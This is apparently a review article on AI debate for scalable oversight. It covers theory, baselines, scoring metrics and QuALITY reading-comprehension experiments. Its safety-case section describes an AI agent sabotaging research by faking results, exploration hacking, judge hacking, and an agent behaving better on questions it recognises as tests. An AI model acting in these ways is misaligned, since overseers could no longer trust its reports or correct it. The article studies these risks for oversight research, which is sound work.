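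The paper describes the computing power Bob needs as comparable to Alice's, but this is generous because the bound on his work grows with the number of subclaims. For ten subclaims, one factor in the bound is about a billion. The proof also constructs Bob with a procedure that nobody could run, because it needs the true answers, so training would have to find him some other way. Because Bob has to adapt to Alice's strategy, the paper recommends updating him several times in training for each update to Alice. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the original theorem caused by a faulty definition of stability.

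*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a shorter account of the protocol, suggests that many independent pieces of evidence can make an argument stable, but leaves open how often real questions have enough of them. In the comments, Irving adds that Bob must know what Alice knows, so the protocol could fail if Alice were a much stronger model than Bob.

In the same discussion, Barnes praised the proof but argued that it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, and Irving agreed. She doesn't think the protocol solves her 2020 examples. In her view, the difficulty had always been to accept long, sound arguments while rejecting obfuscated ones, since anyone could avoid being fooled by rejecting both. This fairly describes what happens to the 1,000-step argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that models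 could give computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims, while debate deals with conclusions that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence.

### How much better could a protocol do?

Li and colleagues propose a simpler protocol that covers the same stable arguments. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. If Bob shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in them, she loses immediately. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those that matter more to the conclusion, and they repeat the process on it until they reach a claim that a person can judge. Bob only has to understand how the argument fits together, not which subclaim is false.

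If a false claim of a majority rests on 66 supporting studies out of 99, at least 17 of the 66 are wrong, so a study picked at random from the 66 is wrong about a quarter of the time. If each study's result rests on a similar majority of 99 claims, and each of those on another 99, doubly-efficient debate would have to cover all 970,299 claims at the lowest level. Under the new protocol, one debate catches a lying Alice with a probability of at least 1/64. Catching her with a probability of 99% takes 293 debates and therefore 293 human judgements.

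This guarantee holds for every question, whereas the guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds on average across questions. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and Li and colleagues expect this to make training easier. They assume that Alice can find a stable argument and answer all its parts, that everyone agrees how the parts combine, and that the person's final judgement is correct.

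Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and reading the answers. For the 1,000-step argument, where ρ is 10 and there are three levels of splitting, their protocol catches a lie with probability at least 1/1,000, a guarantee no better than picking a step at random. Their lower bound means that any protocol that is right at least 90% of the time, whether the argument is sound or flawed, needs at least 800 human judgements when each step requires a separate judgement.

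The bound does not account for what the debaters know about where a flaw is likely to be, and Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could use such knowledge. Barnes had raised a similar possibility in 2025. Mathematicians can quickly check a proposed step in the proof of a primality test, but nobody can quickly find which range of numbers contains a factor. A protocol that distinguished these situations could accept some long arguments that are currently too unstable.

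### Tests with language models

In *When Debate Fails* (2026), Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to train language models to play the prover-estimator game, in what they describe as its first end-to-end test. The tasks required reasoning over long texts and had checkable answers. Guan and Hou carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions but still report misaligned incentives. The theorem covers only equilibrium play, so this result doesn't contradict it, but it is discouraging for a protocol meant for training. Li and colleagues support their protocol with proofs and report no experiments.

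No one has measured how often language models produce obfuscated arguments, although a safety case based on debate would depend on avoiding them. The evidence that they arise naturally comes from human debates in 2019 and 2020. Barnes and Christiano could construct such arguments for every physics question they studied, but Barnes said at the time that they had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. She has since said that her general recipe for constructing them may not work for every claim, and that the honest debaters might have done better with more independent lines of evidence.

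Irving said in 2025 that later experiments on scalable oversight had lacked the statistical power to detect the problem. Barnes would prefer fewer, deeper experiments, with well-trained judges who have to reach the right answer very reliably. She thinks that trying to beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin pushes researchers towards many short, shallow debates, which have little room for an argument too long to check.

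## What is debate compared with, and what counts as success?

A judge who picks the right answer after 75% of debates may have learned something from them, or might have done better without them. To find out, researchers have the judge answer the same questions with some or all of the debate removed. Whether debate appears to help often depends on what they remove.

| Comparison | What the judge gets | What a win for debate would mean |
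|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | The question alone | Debate is better than no help |
| Consultancy | One model's case for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time | Hearing both sides is better than hearing one that may be false |
| Open consultancy | One model's case for the answer it chose | Debate is better than asking a capable model |
| Double consultancy | A separate case for each answer | The debaters' replies to each other help |
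| Single critique | An answer and one criticism of it | Further rounds help |
| Equal computing budget | As much model output as in a debate, but no opponent | The gain doesn't come from extra computation alone |
| Upper reference | The full evidence, or the known answers | Debate leaves little more to gain |

### A judge with no help

In direct answering, the judge model answers alone. If debate can't beat this, the stronger models' arguments haven't helped the judge. Kenton and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the evidence for debate would be strong if it clearly beat direct answering, or even matched a judge who has read the full source material. They also suspect that judge models have had far more practice answering questions than judging debates, so if debate only ties with direct answering, it might win once judges are trained to judge debates.

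Direct answering is much easier to beat in a hidden-evidence setting, where the judge has not read the story that the question is about. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, call this judge "naive". Almost any accurate quotation should help a naive judge, whether it comes from a debate or from a single adviser. Researchers therefore also test a judge who can read the whole story, as an upper reference. A debate score between the naive and full-text scores shows that the debate gave the judge some of the evidence, but not that an opposing debater was necessary.

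The judge's own accuracy at solving problems is also an awkward baseline when its task is to mark a written solution. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles, Elasky and colleagues found that one of their judges, Gemini 3 Flash, solved only 12.5% of the puzzles itself. This shows that the puzzles are hard, but not how well the judge can spot a mistake in someone else's solution. To measure that, they showed the judge the puzzle and the proposed answer with no argument attached. This baseline is also the closest match to ordinary RLAIF, where an AI judge's verdict is the reward.

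A debate can also help just by shortening the list of options. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used only multiple-choice questions that one of two strong models got right and the other got wrong. Weak judges averaged 19.6% alone and 49.2% after a debate, a gain of about 30 points. But the debate narrowed their choice to two options, and picking between those at random would have scored 50%. When the same judges read two separate cases instead of a debate, they averaged 57.0%, about 8 points higher than with debate.

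### Should the adviser choose its own answer?

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a baseline in 2023. In consultancy, one model argues for an assigned answer and may take questions from the judge. Kenton and colleagues ran consultancy twice on each question, once with the model arguing for the right answer and once for the wrong one. They meant this to represent the worst case of training on human feedback, in which people can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

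*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* says the baseline is also worth keeping because it resembles how people already use a single model. That use is closer to open consultancy, though, because an ordinary chatbot picks its own answer.

Some judges agree too easily with a consultant. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists consultancy among the settings that could cause automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's advice too much. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found that GPT-4-Turbo, acting as judge, agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, even before they trained the consultant to persuade. They trained the judge on human verdicts to correct this, partly to make the baseline harder to beat.

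Suppose a judge always agrees with the consultant. If the researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, this judge scores 50%. If the consultant chooses which answer to argue for and is right 80% of the time, the same judge scores 80%. A debate setup with 75% judge accuracy beats the first baseline by 25 points and loses to the second by 5.

Fabien Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024) argued that researchers should use as their baseline a consultant that chooses which answer to argue for, because this baseline is stronger, and simpler than debate. In its main argument, a developer trains the consultant by rewarding it for convincing the judge, then accepts whichever answer it chooses without asking the judge. If the truth is usually easier to argue for, even a model inclined to deceive will learn to argue for it.

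This could work with a very erratic judge. Suppose the judge's ratings average 52 out of 100 for the best case for the truth and 50 for the best case for the falsehood, each with a standard deviation of 20. A judge who compared the two ratings would pick the truth only about 53% of the time. A consultant that can't predict the variation gets the highest average reward by always arguing for the truth. Roger calls the assumptions behind such examples somewhat unrealistic. One is that seeing the two cases side by side doesn't change how convincing the judge finds either of them, whereas debate is supposed to have that effect.

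Open consultancy also lets a model work through a long calculation before choosing which answer to argue for. A debater with an assigned answer has less reason to do this, because half the time the calculation would support the other side.

One of the researchers who had used the even split defended it in a reply to the post. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by deferring to it, without supervising anything, which makes it hard to see which method gives the judge more information. Starting both methods at 50% makes such differences easier to detect. The researcher also pointed out that a model trained by debate would choose its own answer too, picking the one it expected to win with. Roger accepted this point, which means that open consultancy should be compared with a debate in which the model also chooses its answer.

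Another reply questioned whether the truth is easier to argue for when there is no opponent. A judge who hears only one side might accept a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational, or an equally plausible one that it is irrational. If the falsehood is more convincing, a deceptive consultant can argue for it every time, whereas a consultant assigned a side at random would do so only half the time. Roger answered that anyone who knew this about a question should toss a coin instead of consulting an AI. That isn't much help, since a supervisor usually won't know. Roger agreed that debate would probably work better than open consultancy with very capable models, but gave a 70% probability that a trained open consultant would beat debate on QuALITY, a set of questions about long texts.

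Prompted experiments don't settle that question, because they usually ask an untrained model to pick an answer and argue for it before the judge decides. The closest test is the RLAIF baseline in the 2026 training study by Kenton and colleagues, in which one model writes a solution and receives the judge's score as its reward.

The even split is the better baseline for measuring how much a judge learns from an argument. Open consultancy is more relevant to a developer deciding whether to use debate, because the developer would otherwise ask a capable model for its answer.

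### Removing one part at a time

Arnesen and colleagues also tested two stronger forms of consultancy. In the "ensembled" form, the judge rates the case for each answer separately and the researchers average the ratings, which offsets the judge's gullibility without a debate. Suppose the judge gives the true answer an 80% chance after hearing the case for it, but only 30% after hearing the case for the false answer. In ordinary consultancy, the judge accepts both cases and scores 50%. Averaging the two ratings gives the true answer 55%, so the judge gets the question right.

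In double consultancy, the judge reads both cases together. It differs from debate only in that the two sides don't reply to each other, so comparing the two methods measures how much refutation helps. In this study, double consultancy closed most of the gap between debate and ordinary consultancy. The comparison still favoured debate somewhat, because the researchers had trained the consultants to win when the judge read only their case.

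Elasky and colleagues tested whether further rounds help by letting the judge see the critic's opening statement but none of the replies. In their experiments, the opening accounted for nearly all of the benefit. This result is evidence for the value of independent criticism, but it gives little support to the 2018 theory's idea that a long exchange helps by narrowing the dispute.

A debate also uses more computation than a consultancy, which often helps by itself. To check whether this explained debate's advantage, Elasky and colleagues gave the judge two independent consultants instead of one. Debate still did better on programming problems, but they did not run this check on the grid puzzles. Studies of multi-agent discussion usually check for this effect by comparing discussion with a majority vote among the same number of answers.

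Equal budgets are harder to define in training. Kenton and colleagues used half of each training batch for the critic, so the proposer trained on only half as many examples per step. Comparing methods at the same step therefore understates what debate can eventually reach. Comparing each method at its best point avoids this problem but ignores the extra training that debate needs.

### Scoring the verdicts

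Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge picks the right answer. Arnesen and colleagues count a verdict as right if the judge gives the true answer a probability above 50%. A judge who is 51% sure of the true answer therefore scores the same as one who is 99% sure, although these probabilities would give a model very different rewards in training.

A judge is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that it is right on 80% of the questions where it says 80%. The Brier score, a common measure that depends partly on calibration, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A judge that gives an answer a 90% probability scores 0.01 if the answer is true and 0.81 if it is false.

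Measuring calibration requires pooling right and wrong answers. Jiang and colleagues asked the two advising models how confident they were, counted "high" as 75%, and reported Brier scores separately for moves that ended on the right answer and moves that ended on the wrong one. Their models scored between 0.07 and 0.14 on the right ones, where a model that always said "high" would score about 0.06, and between 0.41 and 0.55 on the wrong ones, where it would score about 0.56. The researchers take the low scores as good calibration, but models that are confident about nearly everything would produce much the same pattern.

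Accuracy is misleading when most of the answers are right. If 60% of the proposed solutions are correct, a judge who accepts everything scores 60%. Elasky and colleagues therefore report macro-F1. Call the right answers that the judge accepts true positives (TP) and the right answers it rejects false negatives (FN). The wrong answers it accepts are false positives (FP), and the wrong answers it rejects are true negatives (TN). Then:

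- F1 for correct answers = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)
- F1 for incorrect answers = 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)
- Macro-F1 = the average of the two

The judge who accepts everything gets 0.75 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.375.

But macro-F1 also rewards a judge for accepting and rejecting in balanced proportions, even if the judge is guessing. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) avoids this:

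MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The score runs from −1, when every verdict is wrong, to 1, when every verdict is right. Random guessing gives 0 on average. The table shows three judges who each mark 1,000 answers, 500 of which are correct.

| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses, accepts 50% | 250 | 250 | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
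| Guesses, accepts 90% | 450 | 450 | 50% | 0.40 | 0 |
| Catches half of the wrong answers | 450 | 250 | 70% | 0.69 | 0.44 |

The two guessing judges know equally little, yet their macro-F1 differs by almost 10 points. This matters because judges in a consultancy tend to agree with the only consultant they hear. Elasky and colleagues report gains of 7 to 16 points for debate in the pairings where it helped, and some of that could come from judges agreeing less often. The judges' error rates suggest that this isn't the main cause. Debate reduced how often they accepted wrong answers by 7 to 10 points, while they rejected right answers at roughly the same rate. If they had only become stricter, they would have rejected more right answers too.

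Kenton and colleagues used MCC in their 2026 study because they needed to track a judge while the model it was judging changed. If the proposer's accuracy rises from 65% to 75%, the accuracy of a judge that accepts nearly every answer will rise by almost as much, even though the judge is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. MCC stays near zero for such a judge. The team treats a falling MCC during training as the sign of judge hacking, whether the proposer is getting wrong answers accepted or the critic is getting right ones rejected.

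MCC and macro-F1 treat accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one as equally bad, and neither score alone can show which error a protocol has reduced. Elasky and colleagues argue that accepting a wrong answer does more harm in training, because it rewards the model for flawed reasoning, whereas rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward.

Performance gap recovered puts a gain in proportion:

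(debate − lower baseline) / (upper reference − lower baseline)

In the 2026 study, the proposer's best accuracy was 72.6% with RLAIF, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with RLVR, which uses known answers to provide the reward. Debate's gain of about two percentage points therefore closed 45% of the gap between RLAIF and RLVR. That percentage is sensitive to the RLVR accuracy, which came from a single training run. If the true RLVR accuracy were 75.9%, the lower end of the researchers' interval, the same gain would close about 66% of the gap.

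### Does the truth earn more than a lie?

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that all the measures of the judge share a weakness. They describe a hypothetical protocol, OpenTrust, in which a model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer more than 90% of the time on a sample of school maths problems, so OpenTrust would make a weak judge look very accurate while providing no oversight.

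They propose measuring the model's incentive instead. For each question, they run the protocol once with a model arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for the false one. The agent score difference is

log *p*(true) − log *p*(false)

where *p*(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the model has argued for it, and *p*(false) is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the model has argued for that. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. They needn't add up to 1, because they come from separate runs. Under OpenTrust both are 1, so the difference is 0 however often the model happens to be right.

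In a simultaneous debate between identical models, swapping the sides gives the judge the same arguments, so the new measure is a form of judge accuracy. The change mostly affects consultancy, where researchers no longer have to decide whether to assign the answer or let the model choose it. The judge who always agrees therefore scores 0 instead of 50% or 80%.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used a version based on squared errors, which equals twice the difference between the two probabilities and has a maximum of 2. Four debate formats scored between 1.37 and 1.42, the unaided judge scored 1.24, and a single unopposed argument, their stand-in for training on human feedback, scored 1.23. Consultancies in which the judge could ask questions scored only 0.28 to 0.37. Arguing for the truth rather than the falsehood gained about 70 percentage points of the judge's belief in debate and less than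 20 in consultancy. For the unaided judge, the gap was about 62 points.

The researchers conclude that questioning a consultant made the judge easier to manipulate. But they also told the consultants, and not the debaters, that it did not matter whether their arguments were correct. This difference could account for part of consultancy's poor result.

Debate's lead over the unaided judge is more informative, but it is modest and comes from 100 school maths problems and one judge model, GPT-4o mini. The team calls the experiment small and demonstrative. Changing the number of debate turns made no significant difference, and more persuasive debaters were associated with a stronger incentive for truth.

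A good average can also hide bad incentives. If arguing for the true answer scores higher on 90 questions out of 100 and arguing for the false answer scores higher on the other 10, the average will look good, but a model trained to maximise its score could learn to lie on those 10. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that future work also examine the worst cases. Their method also assumes that a model told to lie behaves like one that has learned to lie, which is uncertain.

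### Better verdicts, better answers or an honest model

Most experiments test whether debate improves the judge's verdicts, usually with debaters not trained against that judge. Some studies therefore also check whether verdicts improve as debaters get better at winning. Arnesen and colleagues ran a tournament between versions of their model from different points in training. Each pair debated every question twice, swapping sides, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, as used in chess. If the judge's accuracy rises with the ratings, the skills that win debates also help the judge. A flat or falling trend would suggest that further training will mostly make debaters more persuasive without making verdicts more accurate.

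A harder standard is that training with debate makes a model answer more questions correctly. To test this, Kenton and colleagues trained models on maths problems with known answers. In the debate and RLAIF runs, they used those answers only to measure accuracy. They looked at both how high accuracy rose and whether it lasted. Lasting accuracy matters because, on a task with no known answers, nobody could tell when accuracy had peaked and stop training there.

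Even this doesn't show that a model is honest. The maths score covers only the final answer, so a proposer can reach the right number by bad reasoning and still get full marks. A model could also be reliable on problems that people can check and deceptive on those they can't.

A claim about honesty needs a longer argument. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues describe what one would look like. A developer writes a safety case to show, with evidence, why a system is safe enough for a particular use. Their example is a slightly superhuman AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by faking results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection, perhaps for 12 hours at a time, and then sends out something like a research paper. Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, and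 their case rests on four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium.
2. At such an equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small share of cases.
3. The error rate stays below a set limit while the agent is in use, because debate training continues.
4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

Experiments can test part of the claim about equilibrium. Kenton and colleagues matched proposers against critics from slightly earlier and later in training, and found that win rates were fairly stable after about 40% of the run. This suggests that both sides had stopped improving, but a better strategy could still exist. A model might even avoid trying a strategy so that training can't reinforce it, which researchers call exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues suggest freezing one debater and continuing to train the other against it. If the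 frozen debater's reward barely falls, that is evidence that the models weren't holding back. They have no robust way to rule out exploration hacking and call this a major gap.

The claim that equilibrium play is mostly correct depends first on a proof that one debate gives nearly the same result as judging the whole tree of possible arguments. Experiments can then test whether people judge the final questions well enough in trial debates, using fields such as maths where the answers are known. But people who judge maths well may still make consistent mistakes about research plans. Studies of judge accuracy contribute mainly to this question of how well people judge. Elasky and colleagues say their study tests only a narrow prerequisite of the safety case, which is whether debate gives a weaker judge a more accurate signal about correctness.

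A developer could test for drift more directly by mixing questions with known answers into the agent's normal work and tracking its errors. This would work only if the agent couldn't recognise those questions and behave better on them.

Debate experiments provide little evidence about how much harm a few errors could do. Buhl and colleagues propose estimating how many bad actions successful sabotage needs and comparing that with the number the agent is likely to get away with. If a run contains 500 actions and the error rate is 1%, five will be bad on average. That might be tolerable if sabotage takes 50 and the agent can't coordinate its errors across runs. The argument doesn't apply where one bad action could be catastrophic. Even where no single action could be, Buhl and colleagues don't consider the case strong with current techniques.

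## Does debate help a judge who cannot see the evidence?

In most experiments on judged debate between 2022 and 2024, two debaters argued about a story that the judge hadn't read. The early experiments found no benefit from debate, and the later ones found a large benefit. The debaters were people or models of the GPT-4 generation, so the accuracies apply to the models of that time.

### Why researchers hide the story

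QuALITY is a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of around 5,000 words. The question writers read the whole story first. Other people then answered the questions, some with only 45 seconds to search the text and some with no time limit. Debate researchers usually pick questions that the hurried readers tended to get wrong and the unhurried readers got right. They keep the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, so a judge who guesses scores 50% on average.

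In his 2024 talk, Michael explained why a story the judge hasn't read can stand in for expert knowledge. Ideally, researchers would test whether a non-expert supervising an AI system can reach an expert's verdict, but such tests are hard to build and repeat. With a story, anyone who has read it counts as an expert, so a judge who hasn't can serve as the non-expert. Because the events are invented, the judge can't fall back on general knowledge.

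Khan and colleagues used stories in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* for a more practical reason. On other sets of questions, the models of the time often conceded when they had to defend a false answer. A long story usually contains something that seems to support the wrong answer, so the models were more likely to argue for it.

A judge without the story can't tell when a debater has made up a scene, so the later experiments use verified quotations. In Khan and colleagues' version, a debater marks the words it is quoting, and a program searches the story for them, ignoring capitals and punctuation. The judge sees whether each quotation matched and is told to trust only those that did.

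The program checks only a quotation's wording, so it will pass a line spoken by a lying character or a sentence that means something different in context. The opponent has to point out such problems. A quotation also can't prove that something never happens in the story.

### Two early studies with no benefit

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to argue for assigned answers to questions about stories. Each argument had up to 500 characters and came with one to three short extracts from the story. The two sides didn't respond to each other. The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds per question. Unlike the judges in later studies, they could open the story, but they didn't have time to read it all.

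The researchers had chosen the wrong answers in three slightly different ways, and the ranges below cover all three.

| What the judge had for 90 seconds | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The story | 62.5–70.2% |
| The story and the extracts | 72.3–74.0% |
| The story, the extracts and the arguments | 67.7–71.7% |

The extracts helped, but adding the arguments lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 points, which the researchers interpreted as no clear effect. In a survey of 91 of the workers, nearly a quarter said they distrusted and ignored the arguments.

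The lack of replies was an obvious possible explanation for the earlier result. For *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), much the same team hired ten professional writers to add counter-arguments. They also tested 32 judges, kept the best 16 and gave them up to five minutes per judgement, again with access to the story.

One question was about the main concern of an alien ship. The right answer was delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one replaced the masters with bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the passage in which the ship says its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. One writer took it at face value, while the other argued that wanting captives unharmed is typical of bounty hunters. Because both sides used the same genuine quotation, it could not settle the question.

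Judges who had only the story and the extracts were right 74.8% of the time. Those who also saw the arguments were right 72.8% of the time, and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. Judges who saw arguments were wrong about 20% of the time, compared with 17% for those who didn't, and both groups abstained on the rest. When the team changed the bonuses to encourage judges to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, 13% to 14% of answers were wrong with or without arguments. None of the differences between judges with and without arguments was statistically significant, but a study with 16 judges could easily miss a small effect.

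Poorly written arguments don't seem to explain the result. The researchers gave a sample of them an average rating above 7 out of 10, and most of the counter-arguments addressed the other side. But for some questions, such as those about a story's mood, both answers were partly defensible.

### Skilled human debaters

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported the first positive result. Its 19 participants, 12 of them members of New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Judges couldn't read the story themselves, but they could question the debaters and continue for as many rounds as they liked, with a small score penalty for each extra round. The study compared debate with consultancy, using human consultants. A consultant could write and quote twice as much per turn as a debater, so that judges could receive the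 same amount of text per round in both settings.

Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). The researchers estimate that the highest achievable accuracy was about 92.5%, because some questions were faulty or ambiguous. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies.

The p-value is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and its calculation assumes the sessions were independent, although many shared stories and participants. The team added consultancy in June 2023, four months after data collection began, so the debate and consultancy sessions did not fully overlap in time. The researchers ran further checks to support their analysis, but the result is moderate evidence for a gain of about ten points, and the exact size of the gain remains uncertain.

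The judges' confidence was also more accurate in debates. The average gap between how sure they were and how often they were right was 11 percentage points, compared with 17 in consultancies. But when they were at least 95% sure after a debate, they were right only 88% of the time.

The researchers then read every session that ended in a wrong verdict, about 25 consultancies and 25 debates. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge never got the key evidence out of a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. A judge who hasn't read the story doesn't know which scene to ask about, but in a debate the opponent can bring it up. Even so, in 46% of the failed debates the honest debater had not made good use of the available evidence. Judges also missed a clear argument in 38% of the failed debates and stopped after a single round in 25%.

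Michael and colleagues expect better debaters to make fewer of these mistakes, but better consultants to hide evidence more effectively. They acknowledge that dishonest debaters would also improve, and that the dishonest debaters in their study may have missed winning strategies.

With GPT-4 in place of the human debaters, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. Human judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. GPT-4 quoted about a third as much new material per round as the human debaters, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was repeated material. It was also less convincing than human consultants when defending the wrong answer. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant did this, compared with 60% when a human did. When GPT-4 defended the right answer, judges were right 74% of the time.

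Michael and colleagues suggest that debate works better, and consultancy worse, when the debaters and consultants are more skilled. Their evidence is that judges were more accurate with people than with GPT-4 in debates and less accurate in consultancies, but neither difference was statistically significant.

### Debaters selected to persuade

A few months later, Khan and colleagues did find an advantage for debate with model debaters. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo argued for three rounds, and a third copy judged without seeing the story. The study also used 21 human judges, who gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. Debates and consultancies were each limited to 900 words in total.

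| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | With the whole story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% (estimate) |

For the model judge, debate closed about 60% of the gap between having no help and having the whole story. Debate also led on a larger set of 400 questions. For human judges, its advantage over consultancy was statistically significant both when they only read a transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could ask questions (p = 0.048). The 60% accuracy for people with no help came from a separate test on 24 other questions, so debate's 28-point gain over that baseline is approximate. The 953 human verdicts also cover few questions, so they provide less evidence than the same number of verdicts on separate questions would.

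To make the debaters more persuasive, Khan and colleagues used best-of-16 sampling instead of training. For each turn, the model wrote 16 versions of its argument, and another copy of GPT-4-Turbo, which also lacked the story, selected the most convincing one. The selection didn't use the correct answer, so researchers could do the same on questions whose answers nobody knows.

The study used a tournament among 20 debaters, made by combining four models with different amounts of this kind of selection, to test whether persuasiveness helped the judge find the truth. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself. The judge was right more often when the debaters were more persuasive. More persuasive debaters were better at defending both right and wrong answers, but the improvement was larger for right answers.

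In consultancy, more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. However, Michael pointed out in 2024 that this AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time, so its 54% accuracy reflects its gullibility as much as the effect of consultancy. People were less gullible, and debate's advantage over consultancy was 10 points for them, compared with 22 for the AI judge. The human figures are therefore a better guide to what the opponent contributed.

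### Why the results changed

No experiment changed the differences between the early and later studies one at a time, but some explanations fit the evidence better than others.

The time limit probably wasn't the main cause. In pilot tests, Parrish and colleagues varied it between 60 and 120 seconds with almost no effect, and allowing five minutes didn't help either. Questions from the judge don't seem to explain it, because Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could ask any. The number of rounds doesn't seem to explain it either. The model judge in Khan and colleagues' study did best after only one or two rounds, and Arnesen and colleagues found that judges were as accurate after one turn as after two.

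The debaters' skill probably mattered, because human judges became less accurate when Khan and colleagues used weaker models as debaters. But skill doesn't fully explain why Michael and colleagues found no benefit from debate with GPT-4. Khan and colleagues' first pilot also used GPT-4 debaters, without selecting for persuasiveness, and debate beat consultancy. Differences in the prompts are a likely reason, since Michael and colleagues say they may not have worked on theirs enough to bring out the model's full ability.

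The later studies differed most from Parrish and colleagues' one-turn study in their baseline. Parrish and colleagues compared judges who had the story, the extracts and the arguments with judges who had only the story and the extracts, so they measured what the arguments added to evidence the judge already had. The later studies compared debate with consultancy and with judges who answered directly without the story, which are both much easier to beat. In the one-turn study, giving judges both the extracts and the arguments raised accuracy by 1 to 5 points over judges who had only the story, even though those judges could search the text themselves.

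The choice of questions also affects how much room a judge has to improve. In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023), Radhakrishnan used randomly selected QuALITY questions and a judge based on Claude 2. Without the story or any training, this judge already scored 67.2%. Reading one argument for each answer raised its score to 73.1%, a gain of about 6 points, compared with 28 for GPT-4-Turbo on Khan and colleagues' more strictly filtered questions. The models, prompts and debate format also differed, so the questions may not explain the whole difference.

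Repeating these experiments with current models would require stories that are not in the judge's training data, since withholding the text doesn't hide the plot from a judge that has memorized it. The QuALITY stories are in the public domain, and Michael and colleagues already thought GPT-4 had probably been trained on them.

### A judge who cannot see the picture

Adhikari and Lapata (2025), in *Debating for Better Reasoning*, applied the same design to questions about images, covering perception, mathematics and college subjects. Two models that could process images debated before a judge that could read only text. The researchers used only questions on which the two models disagreed, and each model defended its own answer, rather than an assigned one, for two rounds.

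One study had four small models debate each other in every pairing. The judge's accuracy after a debate ranged from 58.6% to 60.5% when averaged over each model's debates. After open consultancy, it ranged from 46.5% to 59.9%. The models themselves answered between 30.7% and 55.0% of the same questions correctly.

Debate's advantage over consultancy depended heavily on how good the model was. For the weakest model, debate beat consultancy by almost 13 points. For the strongest, Qwen2.5-VL, debate scored 60.5% and consultancy 59.9%. Someone who could already pick out the best model would gain little in this test by using debate instead of consultancy.

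The judge also had no equivalent of a verified quotation. Each debater wrote a description of the image, and the judge checked whether the debater's arguments agreed with it. This check can expose a debater that contradicts itself, but not one that consistently describes something that isn't there. Adhikari and Lapata acknowledge that an eloquent model could mislead the judge with an imaginary description.

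The judge also had some advantages over the debaters. It had 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while they had about 7 billion each, and it had learned from the outputs of a strong reasoning model. It might have solved a geometry problem itself from the two descriptions. The published comparison doesn't include a judge who reads only the descriptions, so it doesn't separate the value of the debate from the judge's own reasoning.

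### Finding the evidence or judging the argument?

The same uncertainty affects the QuALITY results, because the right quotation helps a judge who can't see the story, no matter who supplies it. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage, which they take as a sign that part of the gain comes from retrieving evidence rather than from checking answers better. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that on three reading tasks, including QuALITY, debate did better than a judge without the article but not better than a judge who had it.

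The strongest support for this objection comes from Khan and colleagues' own tests, which compared debates containing only quotations, only arguments, or both. The model judge was most accurate with only quotations, less accurate when arguments were added, and least accurate with only arguments, because debaters could then lie more easily. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments because people find them more natural to read. Parrish and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about debate, but they found much the same thing in their one-turn study, where extracts helped and arguments didn't.

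Human judges also relied on the quotations. In a survey of 16 of Khan and colleagues' judges, 81% said they mostly used them to decide. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotations badly, which was the most common cause of error.

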